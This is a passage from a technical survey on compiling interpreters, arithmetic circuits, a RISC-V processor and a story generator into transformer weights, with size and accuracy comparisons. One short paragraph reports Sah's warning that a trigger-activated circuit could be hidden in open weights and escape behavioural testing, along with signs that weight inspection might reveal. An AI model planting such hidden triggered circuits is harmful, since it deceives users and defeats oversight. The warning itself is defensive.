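The subtraction takes one layer, where the 2023 machine used three. To find the bit worth P in the result, the MLP drops all higher bits from both numbers and takes the difference D between what is left. The bit is 1 if D is from −P to −1 or is at least P. For 2 − 3, D is −1 at every bit, so every bit of the result is 1, which represents −1 in two's complement. Turkcan checked the method on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

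Two instructions, LOAD and STORE, use a number in memory as an address, which SUBLEQ programs on the 2023 machine couldn't do. Without STORE, writing to a variable position in a Sudoku grid takes about 400 instructions, because the program needs a branch for each of the 81 cells. STORE reduces the write to four instructions and the whole solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

A third instruction, FIND, searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value occurs twice, FIND returns a meaningless average of the two addresses. Percepta's lookup has to resolve the same tie, but Turkcan leaves it to the programmer to keep the values unique.

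Loom's default table has 155 rows and 1,024 columns, enough for 64 memory cells and 928 instructions. Its eight-bit integers range from −128 to 127. About 8,000 of its 4.7 million weights are nonzero. The compiler accepts a subset of C with loops, conditions, fixed-size arrays and simple functions, and it copies the functions into the main program.

| | Percepta | Loom (default) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
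| Width | 36 | 155 |
| Source programs | C and C++, through WebAssembly | A subset of C |
| Integers | 32 bits | 8 bits |
| State | A trace that grows with every step | A table of fixed size |
| Time per lookup | Grows with the logarithm of the trace | Constant |
| Earlier values | Stay in the trace | Disappear when overwritten |
| Speed | At least 6,000 instructions per second on a CPU | About 100 per second on a GPU |

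Loom and Percepta's system both store an interpreter in their weights and receive the program as input, although Turkcan contrasts Loom's "program-independent" weights with Percepta's. They differ in how they keep state. Loom's time and memory per instruction stay constant however long a program runs, but if a program outgrows the table, its author needs a larger model and has to recompile the program.

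Loom takes constant time per step, but the steps can still be slow. In its standard version, each active attention head compares all 1,024 columns with one another, and one instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4080. Its most elaborate demonstration, a shooting game in the style of *Wolfenstein*, executes about 500 instructions per update, which would take about five seconds at that rate. For interactive use, Turkcan provides an ordinary interpreter that bypasses the transformer and a faster engine that skips the zero weights.

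The transformer gave the same results as the ordinary interpreter in all 111 of Turkcan's tests. Of these, 42 test single instructions, 19 test instructions that write to several places or could interfere with each other, and 50 run compiled C programs for up to 1,000 steps. Turkcan also ran an increment instruction on a programmable chip, at about 0.3 seconds per step.

### Independent rebuilds

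Other programmers have built their own versions of Percepta's interpreter. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, by @austegard.com, describes an effort to validate Percepta's claims. The accompanying code, oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, uses a parabolic attention head for every instruction fetch and memory read, with no external interpreter.

*WASM Interpreter Transformer* has about 258,000 parameters. It needs custom software to run because some of its heads use hard-max attention and others compute sums. Tzamos's description of Percepta's model as a completely standard transformer therefore needs qualification. The layers he prints have standard shapes and their attention module applies a softmax, but exact lookups require replacing the softmax or scaling up the scores until it behaves almost like a hard-max.

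The MLX port includes a tool that compares it with Percepta's original on four programs: a greeting, an addition, the Fibonacci numbers and the Collatz sequence. omarespejel's *llm provable computer* adds cryptographic proofs that a run followed the machine's rules. Its verifier currently also reruns the program, which removes much of the benefit of a short proof.

The rebuilds support Tzamos's account of the parabolic lookup but are weaker evidence for the speed claims. The MLX port's comparison, for example, checks that results match on small programs.

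### Why not call an ordinary interpreter?

Language models can already write a Python program, run it in an external interpreter and read the result, so Percepta's transformer should be compared with a language model that has a code tool. The convex hull makes this kind of transformer much faster than it would otherwise be, but the tool is still far faster. Even Python, a slow programming language, performs tens of millions of simple operations per second, thousands of times as many as Percepta's transformer, and compiled C is faster still.

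Tzamos's main reply is that a tool returns an opaque answer, while the transformer's trace shows every step. That advantage is small, because an ordinary interpreter can record the same steps and leave them out when nobody needs them.

Practical advantages have more support. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), which describes circuits inserted into pretrained models, points out that a model with built-in computation is a single file of weights and can run where security rules forbid executing code. A server that generates text for many users at once also doesn't have to interrupt one user's text to call a tool. In the paper's tests, the models continued their sentences after the computation in 98% to 100% of cases. These benefits don't require an interpreter for arbitrary C programs.

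A more ambitious argument for putting an interpreter inside the network is that neural networks are differentiable. Training calculates how a small change in each number would affect the result, and an external Python process doesn't provide this information. If the internal interpreter did, one could train a larger model through it, and training might even adjust the program.

Hard-max attention largely prevents this. In the six-address example, any query between 2.5 and 3.5 returns the value at address 3, so the gradient with respect to the query is zero. Training could still use the gradient with respect to the value to make the value at address 3 larger, but no gradient would indicate that the program should have read address 4. Choosing a token at each step of the trace also blocks gradients.

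A softmax restores the gradient but makes the lookup less exact. If the six scores go into a softmax unchanged, address 3 gets only 56% of the attention. A small increase in the query then raises the average address read by about the same amount, which is a strong training signal. If all the scores are multiplied by 10, address 3 gets 99.99% of the attention, but the average address rises by only about 0.2% of the increase in the query. An interpreter exact enough to run for millions of steps provides almost no gradient for training.

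Tzamos proposes a compromise in which the search returns the k best keys and the head applies a softmax only to those, in time proportional to k + log n. He leaves this for future work, along with pairing the interpreter with a slower, more general model. His demonstrations cover only program execution, so the argument from differentiability has not been tested for Percepta's system.

There is some evidence for integration without it. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Weight-Space Micromachines*, reports that AI agents wrote small modules, including a calculator and a mistake detector, directly as weights and attached them to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. After reinforcement learning with the modules attached, the model solved 80% of the GSM8K school math problems, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning alone. On an instruction-following test, the scores were closer, at 48% and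 46%.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the final answer, so it can teach a model to use a module or an external tool without sending gradients through it. Papailiopoulos compares against a model that has no modules, so the comparison doesn't show whether a calculator in the weights helps more than an external one the model calls.

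## Compiling circuits and processors into pretrained language models (2024–2026)

Percepta and Turkcan designed their transformers to suit their interpreters. A compiler that targets a pretrained host model cannot redesign the model this way, and it must preserve what the model can already do. The first attempts used training to connect a compiled module to its host. In October and November 2026, researchers compiled arithmetic circuits, a processor and a small story generator into Qwen3.5 and similar models without training the host.

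### Why earlier constructions fail in a host model

Tracr and ALTA leave out normalization, but pretrained models such as Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.2 apply a form of it called RMSNorm before a layer reads the residual stream. RMSNorm divides each position's vector by its root mean square. Suppose a compiler stores a 1 in one dimension of a 2,560-dimensional vector whose root mean square is 1. The next layer reads 1. If another dimension holds 500, the root mean square rises to about 10 and the layer reads about 0.1. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah reports that the root mean square varies more than 250-fold.

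ALTA's rules depend on MLP biases, which these hosts also lack. A compiler can keep a constant 1 in the residual stream and use multiples of it as biases, but RMSNorm rescales the constant too.

Tracr and the 2023 looped machine find a position by matching codes in the residual stream. Most recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Qwen3.5 also replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that updates a memory matrix at every token.

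A pretrained model has no unused dimensions to hold a compiled circuit. Sah tried to make room for an arithmetic circuit in Granite by clearing some directions of its residual stream. The circuit got 97.5% of the problems right, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14 to 1,743.

Finally, hosts usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. It represents every integer up to 256 exactly, but rounds 257 to 256. With 32-bit integers, the totals in the SUBLEQ machine's adder are far too large for this format to represent exactly.

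### Joining modules to the host by training

*Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng et al., 2024) attaches compiled neural networks (CoNNs) to a language model. The CoNNs remain separate modules that implement rules, and according to *A CPU Inside an LLM*, trained adapters fuse them with the host. Tracr-Injection puts the algorithm inside the host's residual stream. It removes the host's activations from a chosen subspace and distills the compiled algorithm into the host. The host can adapt to losing that subspace during training, which Granite could not do in Sah's test.

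Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries*, proposed adding memory, registers and a library of compiled programs to a model based on Llama 3. The programs are differentiable, so gradients can pass through them during training. The exact lookups in Percepta's interpreter largely block gradients.

Another approach is to train the compiler. programasweights' *paw-4b-qwen3-0.6b* is a model that turns a written specification into a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify a model's existing weights. The adapter takes up about 22 MB and makes the small model Qwen3-0.6B perform the specified function in about 100 milliseconds per call. The project is meant for "fuzzy" functions, which are hard to define by exact rules. A learned compiler's output is not guaranteed to be correct, which is a drawback for arithmetic.

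### Reading a number at an unknown scale

Sah's compiler calculates all the circuit's weights without training examples. To deal with RMSNorm, it stores a constant 1 next to each value x. RMSNorm multiplies both by the same unknown scale λ, so a layer reads λ and λx. The circuit could recover x by dividing λx by λ, but an MLP has no division operation.

It does have multiplication, because these hosts use gated MLPs, as Percepta's interpreter does. Each hidden unit computes SiLU(g) × v, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Sah's circuit uses a bank of such units with factors α that grow by a constant ratio. Each unit receives −αλ as g and −αλx as v. Writing t for αλ, its output is

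```
x · t² / (1 + e^t)
```

This is small when t is far below 1, because of the t², and when t is far above 1, because of the e^t. So only a few units contribute noticeably at any one scale, and changing λ changes which units these are. The table gives each unit's share of the result for x = 1 when α doubles from one unit to the next.

| α | λ = 1 | λ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 or less | 0.01 | 0.00 |
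| 1/4 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reducing λ to a quarter moves the pattern down two rows and leaves the total the same. In general, if ln α increases in steps of Δ, the circuit multiplies the sum by 12Δ/π² to get x. Sah uses Δ = 0.55, which makes each α about 1.7 times the last. This spacing causes an error of less than seven millionths of x, provided the bank covers the whole range of scales. When Sah replaced the bank with a single gate tuned to a typical scale, the circuit's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

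### Why a threshold takes two layers

Addition also needs thresholds. To carry, for example, the circuit must output 1 if the digits in a column sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network with biases can do this in one layer, but Sah proves that one gated layer without biases cannot do it at every scale.

The proof uses the fact that |SiLU(g)| never exceeds |g|. Halving λ also halves g and v, so the upper limit on their product falls to a quarter. The layer's output must therefore approach 0 as λ does, but a threshold has to stay at 1 whenever x is large enough. If λ has a known minimum, the argument does not rule out a single layer, but the layer would need very large weights. The product of the norms of its three matrices must grow with 1/λ², so a minimum 250 times smaller requires a product 62,500 times larger.

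Sah's circuit uses two layers. The first subtracts the threshold from x and computes s × SiLU(s), where s is a multiple of the difference. This gives 256 for s = 16 and about 0.00003 for s = −16. The second layer uses the bank of gates to divide this result by itself. The output is 1 if the result is large and almost 0 if it is too small for any gate to respond to. RMSNorm rescales the result between the two layers, but the division cancels that scale.

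### Moving digits between tokens

In Granite, the circuit has to copy digits with rotary attention. The score for a token at distance δ from the intended one is a weighted sum of cosines, Σ w cos(δω), with a different frequency ω for each term. Many of Granite's frequencies are so low that their cosines barely change over short distances. With positive weights, the score is 1 for the intended token but at least 0.61 for wrong ones, so they also receive attention.

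Sah gives some frequencies negative weights. The score for the correct token remains 1, and the score at every other distance up to 1,024 tokens drops to −0.355 or below. If there is nothing to copy, the token attends to itself and reads a zero, much as Tracr's start marker receives unused attention. Granite's accuracy was 15.0% with only positive weights.

The Qwen circuit uses 12 of the 24 DeltaNet layers and leaves the ordinary attention layers unchanged. Each DeltaNet layer includes a short convolution, which lets a token read from the three tokens before it. Sah sets the layer's decay so high that its memory empties at every token, so only the convolution carries information between tokens. Several layers in a row can carry a digit across nine tokens.

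The circuit must also handle Granite's tokenization, which groups one to three digits into a token, so a number of up to six digits can be split in any of 51 patterns. When an early version of the circuit wrote its answers one digit per token, Granite's score on 60 school math problems fell from 68% to 37%. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, but Granite had processed the unusual tokens incorrectly, for example as decimals. The score rose to 70% when the circuit wrote digits in Granite's normal groups.

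### Adding width without changing the host

Sah gives the circuits their own dimensions by widening the residual stream from 2,560 to 3,700 dimensions in Granite and to 5,115 in Qwen, and puts zeros in the matrices wherever the old and new dimensions would otherwise mix. RMSNorm still connects them, because it averages over all dimensions. In Qwen, the nearly empty new dimensions cut the mean square roughly in half, which would make every normalized value about 1.41 times too large. Multiplying the normalization weights by √(2560/5115), or about 0.71, corrects this. Without the correction, Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 93.0% to 38.5%.

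The Qwen circuit has 2.39 million nonzero weights, less than 0.06% of the model's total. Standard software stores the zeros too, so the model grows from 4.2 billion to 10.2 billion parameters and its memory use from 7.9 to 19.1 GiB. Sah also wrote software that stores and runs the circuit separately. With this software, the model needs 10.65 GiB and takes 434 milliseconds to process a 2,048-token prompt, compared with 291 for the original model.

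### Six-digit arithmetic and ordinary language

Sah compared the circuits with LoRA fine-tuning on signed addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with numbers of up to six digits. The fine-tuning used 12,800 examples and 400 training steps.

| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| After LoRA fine-tuning | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With compiled circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

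The circuits work, but the comparison is weak evidence against training. Qwen was less accurate after fine-tuning, which suggests this training run went badly. A program that recognises arithmetic and sends it to Python scored 100%.

Some of the remaining errors come from the text around the answer, not the calculation. In a separate test of 1,200 problems, Sah checked only the tokens that the circuit wrote. All of them were correct in Qwen. In Granite, 99.17% of the answers were correct, or 100% when the circuit ran in 32-bit precision. Sah's error bounds guarantee correct carries in 32-bit arithmetic but not in bfloat16, where the evidence comes from tests. An experimental division circuit depends even more on precision, solving all 10,000 test problems in 32-bit arithmetic but 56.1% in bfloat16.

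The host models kept their language ability. Sah tested them on 4,392 reasoning and reading questions, using a procedure fixed in advance. Granite's accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 66.1% to 66.4%. The circuits also stayed off for all 11,134 inputs they were meant to ignore, such as dates, code and longer sums.

This selectiveness limits the inputs the circuits can handle. They ignore an unspaced expression like "888+-25=", and they multiply only if the product is sure to fit in seven digits. They have no loops, so handling longer numbers requires recompiling them and widening the model. Moving them to another host model can also take new work. In Google's Gemma 4 E4B, the upper layers share keys and values, and a simple logic circuit placed there failed. Sah got it to work in the lower layers but has not built the full arithmetic circuit for Gemma.

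A circuit that stays off until a trigger activates it could also be malicious. Sah warns that someone could hide one in openly distributed weights, where ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would not reliably reveal it. Inspecting the weights is more likely to expose it, because these circuits leave traces such as an unexpected width, large blocks of zeros and extreme constants.

### A RISC-V processor in eleven added layers

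A separate circuit for each operation is fast but inflexible. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) instead compiles a general processor into Qwen3.5-4B. The processor implements RISC-V, an open instruction set that ordinary C compilers support, with 32-bit integers and hardware multiplication and division. It occupies 11 new layers placed before Qwen's original 32, and a compiler calculates all of the new layers' weights from a description of the circuit.

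Its memory is the state of Gated DeltaNet layers. In simplified form, a DeltaNet head updates each row of its state that a token's key selects as follows:

```
row_new = gate · row + β · (value − gate · row)
```

The gate determines how much of the old contents survives, and β determines how strongly the head writes. Rows that the key does not select are only multiplied by the gate. Usually, the gate and β are fractions and a key selects a blend of rows, so old information fades and mixes. Agrawal sets both to 1 and uses one-hot keys, which each select exactly one row.

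Suppose three rows hold 5, 7 and 9, and the processor writes 4 to the second. The update gives 7 + (4 − 7) = 4, and the other rows stay at 5 and 9. A gate of 0.9 would shrink those two values to 4.5 and 8.1. Sah's circuit sets the gate to nearly 0, which erases them. The same type of layer can therefore act as exact memory or as a connection with no memory.

A DeltaNet head handles memory more simply than Percepta's interpreter, which has to search a growing trace for the latest write to an address. The head overwrites the old value, and its state stays the same size however long the program runs. The model still has to generate three tokens for each instruction, one for the row to write, one for the value, and one to end the step.

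Agrawal reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V tests and agrees with QEMU, a widely used emulator. It also ran 18 million instructions on its own outputs without an error. It can run C programs and MicroPython, a compact version of Python, but slowly.

Qwen can use the processor without further training because Agrawal relies on tool calls, a format Qwen already knows. Qwen writes a call as it would to use an external calculator, and the added layers write the reply. Agrawal stresses that no external tool does the calculation. However, the system does need a special driver. PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026) explains that the driver loads the processor's basic software into the DeltaNet state and hides the execution trace from Qwen's original layers.

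Agrawal tested the system on arithmetic sets from DeepMind:

| Test set | Qwen alone | Qwen with Python | Qwenputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Longer chains of both | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |

Each set has 40 questions, so one answer changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, and these results do not show a clear difference between Qwenputer and Qwen with Python. If the processor is exact, the few errors probably occur when Qwen writes the request or copies the result. PyTorchKR also notes that the 100% score in Agrawal's chart for another benchmark, NUPA, came from an earlier version with a simpler processor.

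The model has grown considerably. The download page for divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer* lists 9 billion parameters, and the file takes up 18.8 GB. Other programmers have tried similar projects. In *nesformer*, for example, dbreunig tried it with the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor.

### Running a story generator or compiling it

Agrawal's next version, QwenPU, adds a vector unit, which performs the same operation on several numbers at once. QwenPU can run a complete language model, stories260K, as a C program. The model has 260,000 weights and writes simple children's stories. Chawla and Dhiman used it as the baseline for LM², which compiles a story generator directly.

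QwenPU needs about 53,000 host tokens to produce one story token, or about 25,000 per character, since a story token averages 2.11 characters. LM² needs one host token per character, because a single pass through its 40 added layers performs all the calculations for the next character.

For this to work in bfloat16, the story generator must avoid large numbers. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained a new model whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. A neuron adds up its inputs to get an integer z and outputs 1 if z reaches a threshold θ. As in the SUBLEQ machine's adder, two ReLUs compute this:

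```
output = ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)
```

In bfloat16 with θ = 0 and z = 256, the first term should be 257 but rounds to 256, so the output is 0 instead of 1. The compiler can avoid this with a mirrored formula that tests whether z is below θ, which fails only if z is far below θ. If the highest and lowest possible sums differ by no more than 511, at least one of the formulas is always exact.

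The design keeps every sum within this limit. Each of the first layer's 24 inputs contributes an integer from −7 to 7, so the layer's sums span at most 336. In the second and third layers, all weights are −1, 0 or 1 and each neuron has at most 500 nonzero weights, so their sums span at most 500.

Sixteen of the 24 inputs are the story's most recent characters. The other eight come from a memory in DeltaNet layers, which records the character that last followed each short sequence. If "Lil" was last followed by "y", the memory returns "y" the next time "Lil" appears, even if the earlier "Lily" is no longer among the last 16 characters. In preliminary experiments, the memory reduced the prediction loss from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character.

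Bits per character measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. A score of 1 means the model gives the correct next character a probability of 1/2 on average (the geometric mean).

| | QwenPU | LM², small host | LM², large host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Weights in story generator | 260,000 | 5.7 million | 5.5 million |
| Host tokens per character | About 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
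| Checkpoint | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB | About 56 GB |
| Bits per character | 0.894 | 1.145 | 1.132 |

LM²'s generator predicts text less well than stories260K, despite having over 20 times as many weights. Its scores correspond to an average probability of about 45% for the correct character, compared with 54% for stories260K. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the on/off neurons, short input window and simple first layer cause the gap, but they have not tested these separately. Direct compilation also limits which models one can use, whereas a processor can run any model that fits in its memory.

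The main LM² version has a smaller checkpoint than QwenPU because its host model is smaller. With the same host, LM² takes up about twice as much space as QwenPU, because each added dimension also enlarges the host's matrices.

LM² uses one token where the other system uses 25,000, but this ratio doesn't measure the difference in speed, because a token passes through different layers in the two systems. LM² writes 85 to 90 characters per second on an NVIDIA L4 if it skips Qwen's original layers, which contribute nothing while the story generator is active. An earlier version that ran every layer wrote about seven characters per second.

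Adding the generator changed Qwen's other answers only slightly. The small host continued the text exactly as before for 15 of 16 prompts, and the large host did so for 11. The small host also controls when the generator runs. In a test, it ran the generator for all 30 story requests, but also for 4 of 30 other requests, including one about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

Compiling the generator into Qwen avoids running a second model, but that model's 5.7 million weights would take up less than 6 MB at one byte each. The merged checkpoint is more than 16 GB larger than Qwen3.5-0.8B. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model could also run locally and might need fewer resources.

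### Language models that write weights themselves

All these systems use a conventional compiler. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small neural network directly, which they call weight-space programming. Astra receives a game's description and source code and writes the weights in a single reply, without running code or testing the network.

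*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. The networks are far simpler than transformers, with two hidden layers of 32 units and 20,486 weights in total. They choose moves in miniature Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. In the ball game Breakout, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, compared with 517 in the MIT report. They scored 66 in Asterix and 26 in Seaquest, while MIT had reported 53 for both.

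The MIT group compared its Breakout score with that of a network of the same shape, which it had trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. That network scored 25, which was probably a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite a trained network that scored about 679, though its setup may have differed.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks for two new versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. Astra's networks averaged 515 on both. A network it had written for the normal game scored almost nothing on them, so Astra was not simply recalling a known network.

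Like Tracr's models, the networks are sparse and follow an explicit plan. The Breakout network in the MIT report uses only 815 of its weights and six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land, while the bricks are ignored. The second layer moves the paddle to the predicted spot, using weights of up to 1,000 to switch its units fully on or off. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated an Astra network back into Python from its weights, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

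Some models can also edit existing weights. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) quotes the MIT group's finding that Astra raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly but did not make it better at mathematics. According to an analysis cited by Goworek and colleagues, the gain shrinks sharply with other text-generation settings.

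Writing weights works much worse when no short program solves the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra, which had no access to the images, for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%.

Even for games, language models do better when they write ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues used the same prompt to ask for a Python program instead of weights:

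| Model | Game | Program's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Breakout | 580 | About 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asterix | 301 | About 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 | 19–68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Breakout | 129 | Below 5 |

Astra narrows the gap, but its networks still score only half to two-thirds as much as its programs. The earlier models could already devise a good strategy, so the difficulty is mostly in translating it into weights. A model can state a rule such as "move towards the landing column" in a line or two of Python, but to write the network it must express the same rule through two layers of 32 units and get hundreds of numbers right without a test run. The translation also takes a lot of output. At the effort setting used in the MIT experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 used up its whole output allowance on reasoning in five of nine attempts and never wrote the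 weights.

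## How many layers and how much width a program needs

Compiling a program into a transformer proves that a transformer of that size can run it, which gives an upper bound on the size the program needs. It doesn't give a lower bound, which would require proving that no smaller transformer can run the program.

Tracr's `frac_prevs` model uses two layers, but the program needs only one. The model's first MLP computes `is_x`, and the attention head in the second layer averages it. The input code already has a dimension that is 1 when the token is "x" and 0 otherwise, so a head can average that dimension directly in a single layer. One layer is also the minimum. This lower bound is easier to prove than most, because the output depends on tokens at other positions and only attention moves information between positions.

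### Six measures of size

People who call a construction small may mean any of these:

- Distinct layers are layers with weights of their own.
- Passes, or emitted tokens, are the number of times the computer runs those layers.
- Width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.
- MLP hidden size is the number of units inside each MLP, which can be far larger than the width.
- Nonzero weights measure how much the program itself takes up.
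- Numerical precision is the number of bits in each stored number.

In the table, n is the number of columns or graph nodes, N is the number of bits or digits, and V is the number of values a memory cell can hold. A plus sign marks what a compiler adds to a host model.

| Construction | Distinct layers | Passes or tokens | Width | Heads, hidden units or weights | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
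| Tracr, `frac_prevs` | 2 | 1 pass | 14 | 1 active head, 1 active MLP | Seven distinct fractions |
| SUBLEQ machine, 2023 | 9 or 10 | 1 pass per instruction | 8 log₂ n + 3N + 1, plus copying space | 2 heads | Exact totals up to about 2^(N+1) |
| FLEQ, inverting a d-by-d matrix | 13 | 1 pass per instruction | O(d) | At least 3 heads | Finer for smaller errors |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 17 | About n² passes | Constant | 3 heads | Finer as n grows |
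| ALTA, sequential parity | 1 | N passes | 8 | 7 hidden units | Two values per variable |
| ALTA, parity by counting, up to 20 ones | 1 | 1 pass | Grows with the highest count | 31 rules | Must tell 1/20 from 1/21 |
| ALTA, addition | 1 | N + 2 passes | Constant | 884 rules | Categories |
| ALTA, SUBLEQ | 1 | 3 passes per instruction | Grows with V | About V³ rules | Categories |
| Percepta's interpreter | 7 | Up to 5 tokens per instruction | 36 | 63,504 weights | Exact squared addresses |
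| Loom | 8 | 1 pass per instruction | 155 | About 8,000 nonzero weights | Eight-bit integers |
| Sah's arithmetic circuit in Qwen | The host's 32 | 1 token per digit | +2,555 | 2.39 million nonzero weights | bfloat16 |
| Qwenputer | +11 | 3 tokens per instruction | Wider than the host | About 5 billion more stored parameters | bfloat16 |
| LM², small host | +40 | 1 token per character | +4,608 | 5.7 million nonzero weights in the generator | Integers up to 256 |

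### Exchanging one measure for another

Looping reduces the number of weights a program needs but not the amount of sequential work. A nine-layer machine that loops T times does the sequential work of 9T layers. For example, the 2023 machine divides 7 by 1 in 13 passes, so the data go through 117 layers in a row, but the machine stores weights for only nine. A network of 117 separate layers could do the same work in a single pass.

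Multiplying layers by passes gives a fairer comparison of the interpreters. One instruction takes three layers in a row in ALTA's SUBLEQ interpreter, eight in Loom, nine or ten in the 2023 machine, 33 in Qwenputer's added layers, and up to 35 in Percepta's interpreter. But some instructions do more than others. A RISC-V processor can multiply in one instruction, while a SUBLEQ program needs a loop.

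A loop and an emitted token also carry different amounts of information to the next pass. Loom passes on its whole table of 155 by 1,024 numbers. In LM², Chawla and Dhiman encode the next character and its position in 13 bits. Any other information the model retains must be in its cached or recurrent state.

Programs for parity can trade off the number of passes, attention and MLP size. For N bits, the sequential ALTA program with absolute positions needs N − 1 passes and few rules, while the counting program needs one pass and many rules. In a third design, which falls between these two, each position combines its bit with the one to its left in layer 1. In layer 2, it combines the result with the result two places to its left, and later layers reach four places, then eight, skipping any step that would go past the start. For [1, 0, 1, 1], the values become [1, 1, 1, 0] and then [1, 1, 0,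 1], which are the parities up to each position. For 1,000 bits, the sequential program uses 999 layers, the doubling design uses 10, and the counting program uses one layer with 1,001 possible counts.

Chawla and Dhiman's two builds suggest a similar trade-off between layers and width. The one in the small host adds 40 layers and 4,608 dimensions, while the one in the large host adds 16 layers and 9,216 dimensions. Both are story generators with the same basic design, but Chawla and Dhiman did not design them to isolate the effect of depth.

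Trained transformers may work better with a different balance of layers and width. When Papailiopoulos and Claude Code trained a transformer to execute SUBLEQ, a model with six layers and a width of 256 did much better than one with 12 layers and a width of 128, though the wider model also had more parameters (4.9 million against 2.4 million). Papailiopoulos thinks width matters because attention has to carry 32 memory values to the output at every step.

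### Why compilers use more than a program needs

Tracr uses heuristics to assign blocks to layers, so its models can be deeper than necessary. Lindner and colleagues explain that Tracr finds the longest path from the input to each operation, uses that path's length to limit which layer the operation can go into, and then merges layers whose blocks can run in parallel.

If each layer could have any number of heads and hidden units, a compiler could minimize depth for a given list of operations by putting each one in the earliest layer where its inputs are ready. Limiting the width of the residual stream as well makes the problem hard. Running an operation early may leave its result in the stream for many layers, but delaying it may keep its inputs there instead. Ordinary compilers have a similar problem when they order instructions to use few registers. Ravi Sethi proved in the 1970s that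 a version of that problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Even a perfect scheduler would give `frac_prevs` two layers, because it has to place `is_x` somewhere. Getting down to one requires rewriting the program.

Width is often larger than necessary because a variable keeps its space in the residual stream after the last operation that reads it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that theoretical constructions typically write each component of the residual stream only once when there is no need to save dimensions, and Tracr does the same.

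Suppose a program computes four values from an input x, one per layer, and each value takes one dimension:

```
layer 1:  a = max(x − 1, 0)
layer 2:  b = max(5 − 2a, 0)
layer 3:  c = max(x − b, 0)
layer 4:  y = 2b + c
```

With a separate dimension for each variable, the program needs five. But no later layer reads a after layer 2, or x after layer 3, and the stream never has to hold more than two values at once. For x = 3, two dimensions are enough:

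| After | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Change made by the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 3 | empty | |
| Layer 1 | x = 3 | a = 2 | Adds 2 to dimension 2 |
| Layer 2 | x = 3 | b = 1 | Adds 1 − 2 = −1 to dimension 2 |
| Layer 3 | c = 2 | b = 1 | Adds 2 − 3 = −1 to dimension 1 |
| Layer 4 | y = 4 | empty | Adds 4 − 2 = 2 to dimension 1 and −1 to dimension 2 |

As in ALTA, the MLP subtracts the old value while writing the new one. This takes one extra hidden unit if the old value is never negative and two if it can have either sign. Reusing dimensions therefore reduces width but increases the MLP hidden size.

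Once the schedule is fixed, the width needed is the largest number of dimensions in use at any one time, if every value has its own dimension while it is in use. Superposition lets values share dimensions, so it can reduce the width further. In `frac_prevs`, the input codes already fill 12 dimensions, so reusing those dimensions for the two computed variables would reduce the width only from 14 to 12. The compression to six dimensions also drops inputs that the program never uses.

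The compiler behind QwenPU and LM² keeps a neuron's output in the stream only until the next layer reads it. Chawla and Dhiman avoid storing most of these outputs. In their version, the second matrix of an MLP multiplies each neuron's output by its outgoing weights and adds the results directly to the sums for the next layer, so the stream holds the sums instead of the 6,400 neuron outputs. To keep the sums exact in bfloat16, the compiler splits them into parts with at most 256 positive and 256 negative weights.

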